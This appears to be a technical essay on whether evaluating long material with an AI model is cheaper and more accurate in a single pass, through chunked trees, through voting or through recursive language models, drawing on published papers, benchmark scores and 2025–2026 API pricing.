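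The next table applies this formula to the book, with the single pass set to 1.

| Design | Arithmetic | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 tree | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 2021 tree without carried-over context | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| 12 chunks, merged once | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Single pass | 1 | 1 |

On this count, the 13-call tree needs about a third less arithmetic than the single pass but costs 30% more. This is partly because providers charge the same rate per token however long the input is, and partly because they charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, while the formula treats both alike. The higher charge has some technical basis, since a model can process many input tokens at once but has to write its output one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. The arithmetic is therefore only a rough guide to what a call costs the provider.

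In 2021, Wu and colleagues thought that a single model going straight from book to summary would not save much computation at inference, because most of their computation was at the leaves. The leaves did process about 89% of the tokens, but most of their input was carried-over context, which a single pass would not need. By the estimate above, a single pass would have halved the arithmetic. Their remark fits the tree without carried-over context better, since that tree needs slightly less arithmetic than the single pass.

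Newer model designs shrink the length term. In sparse attention, each token attends to a limited number of earlier tokens, so the term stops growing once the input exceeds that number. DeepSeek's V3.2 models, from 2025, select 2,048 tokens. In a GPT-3-sized model, attention over that many tokens would be about 3% of the arithmetic at any input length. Selecting the tokens takes extra computation that still grows with the input, but it requires much less arithmetic for each token than attention does. Compressed attention instead merges blocks of earlier tokens into single entries. If each entry represents 16 tokens, the length term falls to about a sixteenth, though merging may lose detail.

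These designs weaken the computational case for splitting. If the length term were zero, computation would depend only on the number of tokens processed, and every tree would need more computation than a single pass. The 13-call tree would need about 10% more, and the 2021 tree 3.8 times as much. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish enough about their architecture for outsiders to tell where those models fall between the two cases.

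### Surcharges for long inputs

For a time, Anthropic charged more per token for requests with long inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but once a request's input passed 200,000 tokens, the rates for the whole request rose to $6 and $22.50. An input of 200,000 tokens therefore cost $0.60, while one of 201,000 cost $1.21. Anyone just over the limit could save almost half the input cost by splitting the input into two requests.

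In March 2026, Anthropic dropped its long-context surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a 900,000-token request is charged at the same rate per token as a 9,000-token one. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on August 31, still lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for every input length. Willison (2026) noted in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that, at the time, Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI above 272,000 for GPT-5.4.

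OpenAI kept separate rates for at least another six months. In September 2026, it listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 for short inputs and $20 and $75 for long ones. The boundary was again 272,000 tokens. OpenAI's November list has one set of rates per flagship model, but OpenAI does not say there that the surcharge has ended. Google Cloud's list also has a single rate for each Gemini 4 model. For inputs above 200,000 tokens, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still costs $4 instead of $2 for input and $18 instead of $12 for output.

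The surcharge could determine which design was cheaper. A codebase of 900,000 tokens, for example, just fits in GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000. An evaluator could process it in a single pass, or split it into 90 chunks of 10,000 tokens, write a 500-token note on each, and merge the notes in one last call.

| Prices | Single pass | 90 chunks, merged once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | $18.03 | $11.72 |
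| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | $7.22 | $9.38 |

In September splitting cost 35% less than a single pass, but two months later it cost 30% more. The newer model is cheaper for both designs, but most of the reversal comes from its having no surcharge for long inputs. In a GPT-3-sized model with ordinary attention, the split version would need about a sixth of the arithmetic of the single pass, but customers paying flat rates get none of that saving. Flat rates may mean that long inputs have become cheap to process, or that customers with short requests are subsidising those with long ones.

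Larger windows can also save tokens by avoiding repeated work. In customer comments published with Anthropic's March announcement, the developers of a code-review agent described splitting any change too large for a 200,000-token window, which took more passes and lost connections between files. Another customer reported using fewer tokens overall after raising the window from 200,000 to 500,000. These comments are weak evidence because they came without measurements and Anthropic chose them to promote a product, but they match the calculation for the book, where small windows caused most of the extra cost.

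### Whether recursion makes each token cheaper

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* argues that recursion reduces the computation needed to generate each token. The model pauses its current context and opens a new one for each subtask, so attention covers only the active context. A model that kept all its work in one sequence would have to process the whole sequence for each new token. The paper estimates the speedup as the combined length of all open contexts divided by the length of the longest one, so ten open contexts of 1,000 tokens each would give a tenfold speedup.

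But the tenfold reduction applies only to attention. For a GPT-3-sized model at the end of a 10,000-token sequence, attention makes up about 12% of the arithmetic, so cutting it to a tenth lowers the total by only about 11%. The reduction becomes large when the combined length is very large. With a hundred open contexts of 10,000 tokens each, or a million tokens in all, the total arithmetic per token would fall about thirteenfold. Sparse attention would make the reduction smaller because it already limits the work per token in a single sequence.

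The estimate also assumes that the system saves its intermediate results for each paused context and loads them when a subtask returns. Otherwise, the model has to process the whole paused context again. A 10,000-token context that opens 12 subtasks one after another would then need 120,000 extra tokens of processing, as much as reading the whole book. Commercial prompt caching, a discount on text that the provider has already processed, avoids much of this expense.

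A method with cheaper tokens can still cost more if it uses more of them. The paper notes that its general method may need exponentially deep recursion and may solve the same subtask repeatedly, which increases the number of generated tokens unless the system reuses earlier answers. Some versions also include the original problem in every subtask's context, as in the paper's logic puzzle experiment, where each step of the search got its own context. This costs little for a short puzzle but would be very expensive for a whole book.

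In the puzzle experiment, models had to decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions could all hold at once. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to search for an answer recursively, using easy and medium puzzles. It reached 98% accuracy on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model without this training, scored 88%, 64.8% and 51.4%. The comparison shows that a small model can learn to search recursively, but it does not separate the effect of recursion from that of specialised training.

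A second experiment separated the two more clearly. The researchers trained three small models of the same size to determine the winner of Go positions on a 4×4 board. One wrote all its reasoning in a single sequence, one could erase parts of its sequence and keep summaries, and one used recursion. The largest context processed at any step was 16,356 tokens for the single sequence, 595 with erasing and 54 with recursion. All three models gave the right winner at least 96% of the time. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the full correct search in 38.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the single sequence and 5.6% with erasing.

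In the Go case, recursion saved context without losing accuracy, but Go has exact rules and the answer to a subtask is either a win or a loss. In evaluation, a subcall often has to report an ambiguous passage or a tentative suspicion, which takes more tokens to describe and is easier to get wrong.

The theoretical benefit is also smaller for the shallow trees that evaluators would normally use, such as the 2021 book tree. The paper proves that recursion to a fixed depth can do no more than a single context that periodically summarises its earlier work. The exponential advantage appears only when the depth can grow with the problem. Recursion also saves context only on a model's working notes, not on the material it has to read. The paper notes that recursion helps with a fact hidden in a long document only once the relevant text is in the active context or the model has another way to retrieve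 it. An evaluator who does not know where the problem is still has to pay for calls that together cover every page.

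## Errors from splitting, from merging and from length

Each call in a tree can introduce an error. Suppose each of the 224 calls in the 2021 book tree is right 99% of the time, and errors in different calls are independent. The final answer then has about a 10% chance of being right (0.99^224) if it requires all 224 calls to be right, and about a 96% chance (0.99^4) if it requires only the four calls on the path from one passage to the root.

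Which figure is closer depends on the task. Confirming one date in a summary depends mostly on the path from the passage that gives the date. Certifying that a codebase has no security flaws depends on every leaf, because any leaf can raise a false alarm. With 200 leaves and a 1% false-alarm rate per leaf, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, and the calls above have to reject it without having the code in their input. Errors matter less when the result is an average of many separate scores, because one wrong score barely changes the average and errors in opposite directions cancel.

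If all 224 calls must be right, each can fail only about once in 2,100 times for the tree to be right 90% of the time. With 13 calls, 99% accuracy on each is enough for all of them to be right 88% of the time, but each call has a much longer chunk to process and may be less accurate as a result. A single pass has only one call that can fail, but also the longest input. The comparison therefore depends on how fast accuracy falls as inputs grow and how much information a tree loses between calls.

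### Three places to lose quality

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide a tree's losses into three parts. They start from fidelity, the share of the ideal score that a system keeps. A system with a fidelity of 0.8 scores 80% as well as the ideal answer would. Their equation is:

system fidelity = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity

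Task fidelity is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every chunk call wrote the best possible note in the required format and the best possible merging call combined the notes. Aggregator fidelity compares the actual merging call's score with that of the best possible merging call when both receive the best possible notes. Model fidelity compares the actual merging call's score on the real notes with its score on the best possible notes.

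Chapter 11 of the regulator's report corrects a figure of 40 accidents to 55, and that correction could be lost in any of these ways. If the notes have no room for corrections, the loss is in task fidelity. If the chapter 11 note includes the correction but the merging call leaves it out, the loss is in aggregator fidelity. If the chapter call fails to extract the correction, the loss is in model fidelity.

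If the three fidelities are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps 0.684 of the ideal score. Xu and colleagues define log loss as minus the natural logarithm of fidelity, which turns the product into a sum. The log losses in this example are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.223, which add up to about 0.38. When all three fidelities are close to 1, adding their shortfalls from 1 gives nearly the same total.

The equation is true by definition because the intermediate scores cancel. It is useful for showing which repair could work. For example, a stronger model cannot raise task fidelity, but a different format for the notes can. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks was to find a number by its rank in a long list. Suppose the question is which number is second smallest, and the two chunks are 1, 5, 9 and 2, 6, 7. If each call returns the second smallest number in its own chunk, the merging call receives 5 and 6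 and cannot recover the right answer, which is 2. If each call returns its two smallest numbers, the merging call receives 1, 5, 2 and 6 and can find the answer, but few questions about a novel or a codebase have such a neat solution.

The three terms are also hard to measure separately, because doing so requires perfect notes for comparison. Xu and colleagues could not observe the terms directly in their experiments, so they varied the chunk size and looked at how far the chunked results differed from single-pass ones.

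### When splitting should win

The paper's main theoretical result is that a tree of weaker models will beat a single pass by a stronger model on every input beyond some length. The proof assumes that the single pass's log loss grows faster than linearly with input length, so that its loss per token rises without limit. It also assumes that each fixed-size chunk adds at most a constant amount of loss, including the overhead of merging. The tree's log loss then grows at most linearly, so the single pass's loss eventually exceeds it.

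The proposition does not give the crossover length. Suppose a single pass has a log loss of 0.1 at 100,000 tokens, growing with the square of the length, and a tree has a log loss of 0.02 for every 10,000-token chunk. At 100,000 tokens, the single pass keeps 90% of the ideal score and the tree keeps 82%. They tie at 200,000 tokens, where both keep 67%. At 400,000 tokens, the tree keeps 45% and the single pass keeps 20%, but an evaluator would not want to rely on either result.

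The first assumption is strong, because fidelity already decays exponentially when log loss grows linearly with length, and the assumption requires a steeper fall. Some of Xu and colleagues' results fit it. They gave models whole lists of random key-value pairs, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens long, and asked for the value paired with a given key. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 0.91 at 64,000 tokens to 0.15 at 128,000, so its log loss rose 20-fold when the length doubled. But GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, scored 1.00 at every length.

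GPT-4o's accuracy at finding numbers by rank fell from 0.54 at 64,000 tokens to 0.33 at 128,000. Its total log loss rose 1.8-fold as the length doubled, slightly slower than linear growth. But its accuracy was only 0.67 at 1,000 tokens, and the loss above that 1,000-token level more than tripled. Whether this model fits the assumption therefore depends on whether the loss at 1,000 tokens is subtracted, and a few lengths cannot establish what happens in the limit.

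For many evaluations, the assumption cannot hold in the limit. A judge that guesses on balanced pass-or-fail questions is still right half the time, so its log loss never exceeds about 0.69. The proposition could still be a useful guide at moderate lengths, before the judge starts guessing. Once the material exceeds the context window, no theorem is needed to favor a tree, because the single pass cannot run.

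The second assumption also has a problem. In Xu and colleagues' system, one last call merges the notes from all the chunks, so its input grows with the material. With a 500-token note on each 10,000-token chunk, the 13-million-token agent run that Pilditch and colleagues examined would produce 650,000 tokens of notes. If long inputs confuse models, they will also confuse the one merging the notes. Merging in several levels avoids this by keeping each call's input short, and the researchers allow for it in their justification of the proposition.

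More levels do not help if the task becomes harder to split as the material grows. In a consistency check, any two chapters could contradict each other, so the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of chunks. Twelve chapters make 66 pairs, and 200 passages make 19,900. The proposition assumes that losses from splitting grow no faster than linearly, which is reasonable for looking up facts but much less so for checking consistency.

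### Where splitting helped and where it failed

Xu and colleagues tested splitting on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. A planner model wrote the instructions, one call processed each chunk, and a last call by the same model merged the results. They tried chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares a single pass with splitting at the best chunk size for two of the models. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the measure can differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

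| Task | GPT-4o-mini, single pass | GPT-4o-mini, best chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, best chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value by its key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Finding a number by its rank | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Questions with four options | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarising a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
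| Naming a masked character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped on the first five tasks, sometimes enough to make up for a weaker model. At finding numbers, both models scored much higher when the text was split into chunks than GPT-4o did in a single pass (0.33). The summary scores are weaker evidence because they measure shared wording with a reference summary, which is a poor measure of accuracy.

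These figures also overstate the benefit of splitting, because they use the best of seven chunk sizes, chosen after the results were known. For Llama on open questions, only 16,000-token chunks did better than the single pass. One other size tied with it, and five did worse. An evaluator who picked a size without testing would probably have lost accuracy. The researchers found that a trial on five documents per size was enough to find Llama's best size for this task, so the testing need not be extensive.

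The last task was to name a character whose name the researchers had masked in a script. Clues to a character's identity lie in conversations throughout the script, and the model gets only a few of them in a call with one chunk. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.04 with 1,000-token chunks to 0.17 with 64,000-token chunks, and was 0.18 in a single pass. Splitting therefore lowered accuracy on this task, but accuracy was low even in a single pass.

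Overlapping the chunks, which keeps some of the context on both sides of each cut, made little difference to results on the masked characters, and 1,000 tokens of overlap lowered Llama's best score on open questions from 0.63 to 0.54. Giving Llama only the passages picked out by a keyword search raised its score at looking up values from 0.15 to 0.81, but lowered its score on open questions from 0.56 to 0.14. Search works when the question contains the words to search for, and an evaluator looking for unknown problems does not have those words.

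All the models in these experiments date from 2024, and the single-pass scores are the most likely to have changed since. Even in 2024, a stronger model could do better with the whole book. In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models write profiles of the main characters of recent novels. For 47 novels of under 120,000 tokens, GPT-4-Turbo wrote each profile in three ways: in one pass, by merging notes on 3,000-token chunks, and by updating a running profile chunk by chunk. Another model then rated each profile from 1 to 5 for factual agreement with a reference profile based on experts' analyses.

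| GPT-4-Turbo's method | Average agreement | Relationships | Events | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 3.95 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 56.8% |
| Merging | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 51.9% |
| Updating | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 61.1% |

The single pass also did best on the other two parts of the profile, the character's attributes and personality. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reading the whole book at once keeps the story coherent and lets the model pick out what matters, since details about a character are spread unevenly through a book. Merging was weakest on events, which often make sense only in light of earlier ones.

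In the last column, however, updating did best. This column shows how often a model given only the profile could pick the right motive for a character's decision from four options. Judging from the percentages, there were about 162 questions, so updating beat the single pass by only seven answers. The test was also not very sensitive. On the full set of 126 novels, the model got 41% right with no profile and 63% with the expert-based one. The agreement scores are better evidence, and they favour the single pass, though chunks larger than 3,000 tokens might have narrowed the gap.

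### Giving the merging call the source

In a plain tree, the merging call receives only the notes, with no source text to distinguish true statements from invented ones. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) also gave it passages from the original text. They used Llama 3.1 models to summarise 151 sets of US court documents and 194 books, all longer than 100,000 tokens and split into 8,000-token chunks.

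To choose the passages, they used a separate program trained to extract the most important sentences from each chunk, searched the chunk for passages that resembled its summary, or had the model cite passages as it wrote the summary. The next merge then used the passages either alongside the summaries or in place of them.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the table gives two scores for the book summaries. The first measures how well a summary's facts match those in an expert's summary, counting both wrong and missing facts. The second measures how consistent the summary is with the book.

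| Method | Match with expert summary | Consistency with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Plain merging | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Merging with extracted sentences added | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Merging with extracted sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Merging with cited passages only | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Adding sentences from the source modestly improved on plain merging. Summaries built only from cited passages (last row) were the most consistent with the book but matched the experts' summaries worst. They tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A single measure can be misleading because a summary can be faithful to minor details while leaving out most of the plot.

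Ou and Lapata checked by hand the claims in summaries of one book, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. Merging with extracted sentences added got 72.7% of claims correct, compared with 59.1% for plain merging, 60.0% for the single pass and 48.8% for extracted sentences alone. The summaries in *FABLES* averaged about 24 claims each. If Ou and Lapata's summaries had a similar number, the gain over plain merging was about three claims, so this check supports the method only weakly.

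The single pass was also at a disadvantage in this study because many of its summaries came from incomplete texts. The books averaged about 133,000 tokens and the court documents about 156,000, but the models' context window was 128,000, and Ou and Lapata cut off whatever did not fit.

This repair would add 500 tokens of source text for each chunk, or 6,000 tokens in total, to the merging call's input in the 13-call tree for an average book. At the March 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.6, that would raise the cost from 79 to 82 cents.

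Whether it would catch the corrected accident figure depends on how the system picks its passages. If the note on chapter 11 omits the correction, a search based on that note will probably miss it too, and so will the note's citations. Extraction works from the chapter itself, so it could still pick up the correction if the program ranks that sentence as important. A merging call that could request any part of the source would be more flexible, but something would first have to prompt the request.

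### Voting on each step

Another repair is to run each step several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that keeps sampling answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a task has s steps, each call handles one step, and a call is right with probability p. If there is only one rival wrong answer at each step, which is the worst case, the chance that the whole task comes out right is:

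(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With 224 steps and p at 99%, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of an entirely correct result from 10% to 98%. The expected cost of the task is about:

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

where c is the price of one call. In this example each step takes about 2.04 calls on average, so the tree costs about twice as much as it would without voting. If each call is right only 90% of the time, a lead of two gives just a 6% chance of an entirely correct result. A lead of four gives 97%, at about five calls per step.

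The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At 99% accuracy per call, a lead of two votes is enough for a 90% chance of success on 224 steps, and a lead of four is enough for a million steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the strategy and the current position, and asked for one move per call. A move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, and the system made every move correctly. They used their cost formula to choose this small model over more accurate but more expensive reasoning models.

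Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a call is right 40% of the time and one wrong answer accounts for the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%. Voting also works much less well if repeated calls on the same step tend to make the same error. The Hanoi system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in those cases. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. Even with the filter, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

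Repeated calls probably make more similar errors in evaluation than in moving disks. Ten calls on the *Pride and Prejudice* passage from the 2021 experiment would probably all mistake the invitation to dance for a marriage proposal, because the context needed to correct the mistake is outside the passage. In Xu and colleagues' terms, voting can raise model fidelity and perhaps aggregator fidelity, but it cannot raise task fidelity.

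Counting votes also requires deciding when two answers agree. The Hanoi system required an exact match, which would suit a pass-or-fail verdict on one requirement but not a 500-token note. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers mean the same thing, but this would add calls and another source of error.

They argue for small steps because voting becomes expensive when each call handles many steps. If a call handles m steps and p is the accuracy per step, the cost is divided by p^(m−1), because two long answers rarely match in every step. At 99% accuracy per step, the task costs about 2.7 times as much with 100-step calls as with single-step calls, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000-step calls.

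That penalty applies to long outputs, not long inputs. A single pass over a whole book can return a one-word verdict, so an evaluator can repeat the pass and take a vote. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, stopping when one answer leads by three votes gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time, after an average of 3.7 passes. At 61 cents per pass, this costs about $2.28, less than one run of the 2021 tree. The weak point is again the assumption of independence, because a passage that the model overlooks once may be easy to overlook again.

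### How accuracy falls in a single pass

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them all equally well. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on tasks that stayed equally simple while the input grew. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it works on retrieval, which supplies models with short, relevant passages, but it published the code so that others could repeat the tests.

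Most of the experiments hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered. Accuracy fell faster when the sentence and the question had less similar wording. Even one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that does not answer the question, also lowered accuracy, and the harm grew with the length of the text. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. The regulator's problem is similar, because the outdated accident figure resembles the corrected one.

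The models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and the researchers could not explain why. This is a concern for evaluating books and reports, which are written to be coherent.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and shorter versions of about 300 tokens contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the shorter versions. Letting models reason before answering improved results with both versions but did not eliminate the difference. The difference was largest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer. In one case, the model's response was that the history did not include the necessary dates, although they were there.

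A tree could not recover all of this gap, because the short versions came from people who already knew which parts were relevant. A tree has to process all 113,000 tokens to find those parts, and each of its calls may miss some of them or pass on distractors. Chroma's results show that irrelevant text does harm, but not that splitting would remove the harm.

### Long-context scores in 2026

The decline is now much smaller on some tests. One of these, MRCR, uses a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the second version of the test at a million tokens, and said developers no longer needed "lossy summarization" for long material. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens,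 in the version with eight similar requests.

MRCR is harder than finding one odd sentence because the similar requests act as distractors. But the question still specifies exactly what to find, and the model has to do little else. GraphWalks requires more steps. The input is a long list of links between randomly named points, and in one version the model must start from a given point and follow the links outward. Agentpedia, which takes its figures from Anthropic's documentation, gives results for Claude Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8.

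The table shows fidelity scores at two lengths and how much the log loss rises between them.

| Test and model | Shorter input | Longer input | Increase in length | Increase in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| MRCR, GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 | 2 times | from 0 to 0.04 |
| GraphWalks, Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| GraphWalks, Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 4 times | 2.5 times |

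GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the assumption that log loss grows faster than linearly with input length. On GraphWalks, both Claude models' log loss grew more slowly than input length, even though Chroma notes that longer inputs also contain larger and harder graphs. GPT-6 Astra lost so little that, for a task like MRCR, a tree could hardly improve on it at any length that fits in the window. Two lengths per model are too few to establish a trend, but these results give little support to the idea that single passes must collapse as inputs grow.

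How far these results apply to evaluation is less certain, because both tests have exact answers and tell the model what to look for. A judge of a codebase or an agent's record often has to notice a problem nobody described in advance and decide whether it matters. A model could score 100% on MRCR and still overlook the correction in chapter 11, because nothing in the question would point to it.

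The developers still use notes for longer work. OpenAI introduced an experimental feature with GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding agent, because repeated summaries of a long session can omit details such as why a fix failed. The model keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Anthropic supports its claim that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens with evidence from long tasks in which the model used its own notes. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved files improved Fable 5's results three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

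## Recursive calls and single calls measured on the same tasks

A recursive language model (RLM) makes its own plan as it works, whereas a fixed tree follows a plan set before any model processes the material. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the method and compared its accuracy and price with those of single calls on the same questions. With GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, the RLM was more accurate on all four of the paper's main tasks. It cost about three times as much as a single call on a counting task, twice as much on a pairing task, and slightly less on questions about code.

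### How an RLM works

A recursive language model (RLM) stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session, outside the model's context window. The root model receives the question, the length of the input, and instructions for accessing the text. It then writes code, which the session runs. The code can search the input, split it, call a model on any piece, and save the results in new variables. The root model sees only a shortened version of what the code printed, so its context stays small. It keeps writing code this way until it marks an answer as final, often by naming the variable that holds it, and the system returns that answer.

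Because the calls happen inside the code, a three-line loop can call a model on each of 3,000 lines or on every pair of chapters, while an agent that has to write out each request to a helper can make only a few. Code can also assemble an answer longer than the model could write in one call.

Zhang and colleagues limited the recursion depth. At depth 0, the root model has the Python session but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths it can also call RLMs with their own sessions.

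The plain tree for the regulator's report always makes 16 calls, which together process every page. An RLM might search all 12 chapters for "accidents", find the figure of 40 in chapter 3 and the correction to 55 in chapter 11, and send both paragraphs to one call. That would use much less compute, and no merging call would have to reconcile two notes. But if chapter 11 uses the word "injuries" instead, the search misses the correction, and nothing in the method guarantees that any call will process that chapter.

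The published recursive runs vary in strategy and cost. One question asked who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew, and the evidence was somewhere in 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 searched for words such as "festival", found a promising passage, sent it to one sub-call and checked the answer with two more. The run cost 8 cents. Reading every document would have cost about $2 at the price the researchers assumed for the smaller GPT-5-mini. Another run, on a question about a codebase of 900,000 tokens, cost 27 cents. There, GPT-5 divided the code into parts, queried a model about them and combined the findings in a last call, much as a fixed tree would.

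### Tasks that grow at different rates

The researchers chose tasks that differ in how the work grows with the length of the input. In S-NIAH, the model looks for one phrase or number in unrelated text, so there is one thing to find however long the text is. In OOLONG, the model gets a list of trivia questions and has to answer a question about the whole list, such as whether more of them call for a number or a description. It has to classify nearly every line, so a list twice as long takes twice the work. In OOLONG-Pairs, each line also has a user number, and the model has to find every pair of users who meet some condition, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

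The other two tasks are closer to ordinary use. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions that require combining information from several documents out of 1,000.

Of the five tasks, OOLONG is probably the closest to evaluation, because a judge that has to check every page also does work in proportion to length. S-NIAH is the least like evaluation, and GPT-5 did well on it in a single call even as the text grew, which left the RLM little to improve.

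### Scores and costs

The table gives each method's score out of 100 and its average cost per question.

| Task | Input tokens | Single call | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 | RLM, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0, $0.13 | 62.0, $0.11 | 66.0, $0.15 | 58.0, $0.15 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | too long | 91.3, $0.99 | 92.0, $0.55 | 92.0, $0.51 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0, $0.14 | 56.0, $0.43 | 56.5, $1.10 | 58.0, $0.51 |
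| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1, $0.16 | 58.0, $0.33 | 65.5, $0.33 | 76.0, $0.39 |

Extra depth clearly helped only on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose by 18 points for 6 cents more. That test had just 20 questions. OOLONG had 50, so the 12-point gain over the single call amounts to about six questions, and the gain from depth 1 to depth 3 to about one. (The depth-3 costs for OOLONG and BrowseComp-Plus are identical in both mean and spread, which may be a copying error.)

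At depth 0, where the RLM makes no sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 58.0 on CodeQA and 88.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, so most of the gain on those tasks came from keeping the input outside the context window and searching it with code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did about as well as the RLM on both when it ran GPT-5 with the input in a file. On OOLONG, depth 0 scored only 36.0, worse than the single call. Code alone cannot easily identify what kind of answer a trivia question needs, and sub-calls raised the score by 20 points. Recursion therefore seems to matter most when a model has to make a small judgement about every part of the material, as many evaluations require.

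### The price of a correct answer

Dividing cost by accuracy gives the price of each correct answer. On OOLONG, this is 32 cents for the single call and 77 cents for the depth-1 RLM. On CodeQA, the RLM is cheaper, at 18 cents compared with 54 cents for the single call. OOLONG-Pairs is scored by F1 rather than by the number of correct answers, and each F1 point cost $1.60 with the single call and just over half a cent with the RLM.

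This ratio is a poor way to choose a judge because it rewards cheap guessing. CodeQA has four options per question, so random answers would cost nothing and score about 25, one point more than GPT-5 scored in a single call.

The cost per avoided error is a more useful measure. Over 100 OOLONG questions, the RLM would cost $29 more and get 12 more answers right, or about $2.40 for each extra correct answer. That is cheap compared with an hour of an expert's time, but expensive for a training run that needs a million verdicts.

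The same 43 cents would cover three single calls, which cost 42 cents in total. A vote among their answers might narrow the gap, provided GPT-5 does not make the same mistakes each time. Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with several kinds of agent but not with repeated single calls, so their results do not show which is the better use of the money.

The cost of RLM runs also varied widely. On OOLONG, the standard deviation of the cost was 2 cents for the single call, 85 cents for the depth-1 RLM and $3.25 at depth 2. For example, 45 runs at 15 cents and five at $3 would have about the same mean and standard deviation as the depth-1 runs. In the researchers' overall comparison, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median single call, but the RLM's mean cost was higher because some runs kept going when they had trouble finding an answer.

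The total cost of evaluating thousands of documents depends on the mean cost per run, not the median. A spending cap would cut off the most expensive runs, but these are often the difficult cases, and the evaluator would still need a verdict on them.

### What else differed between the methods

The GPT-5 comparison understates the cost of recursion because the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. The paper mentions no cheaper substitute for Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, the depth-1 RLM again scored higher than a single call, but the costs were very different.

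| Task | Qwen3-Coder, single call | Qwen3-Coder, RLM at depth 1 | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 20.0, $0.13 | 56.0, $0.92 | 7 times |
| OOLONG | 36.0, $0.06 | 48.0, $0.61 | 10 times |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1, $0.05 | 23.1, $1.02 | 20 times |

Some of this was waste. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls for a simple task where GPT-5 made about ten, even after the researchers added a warning to its instructions. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, which cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder built a full list of pairs in its first step. It then regenerated the list five times and returned a different answer, which was wrong.

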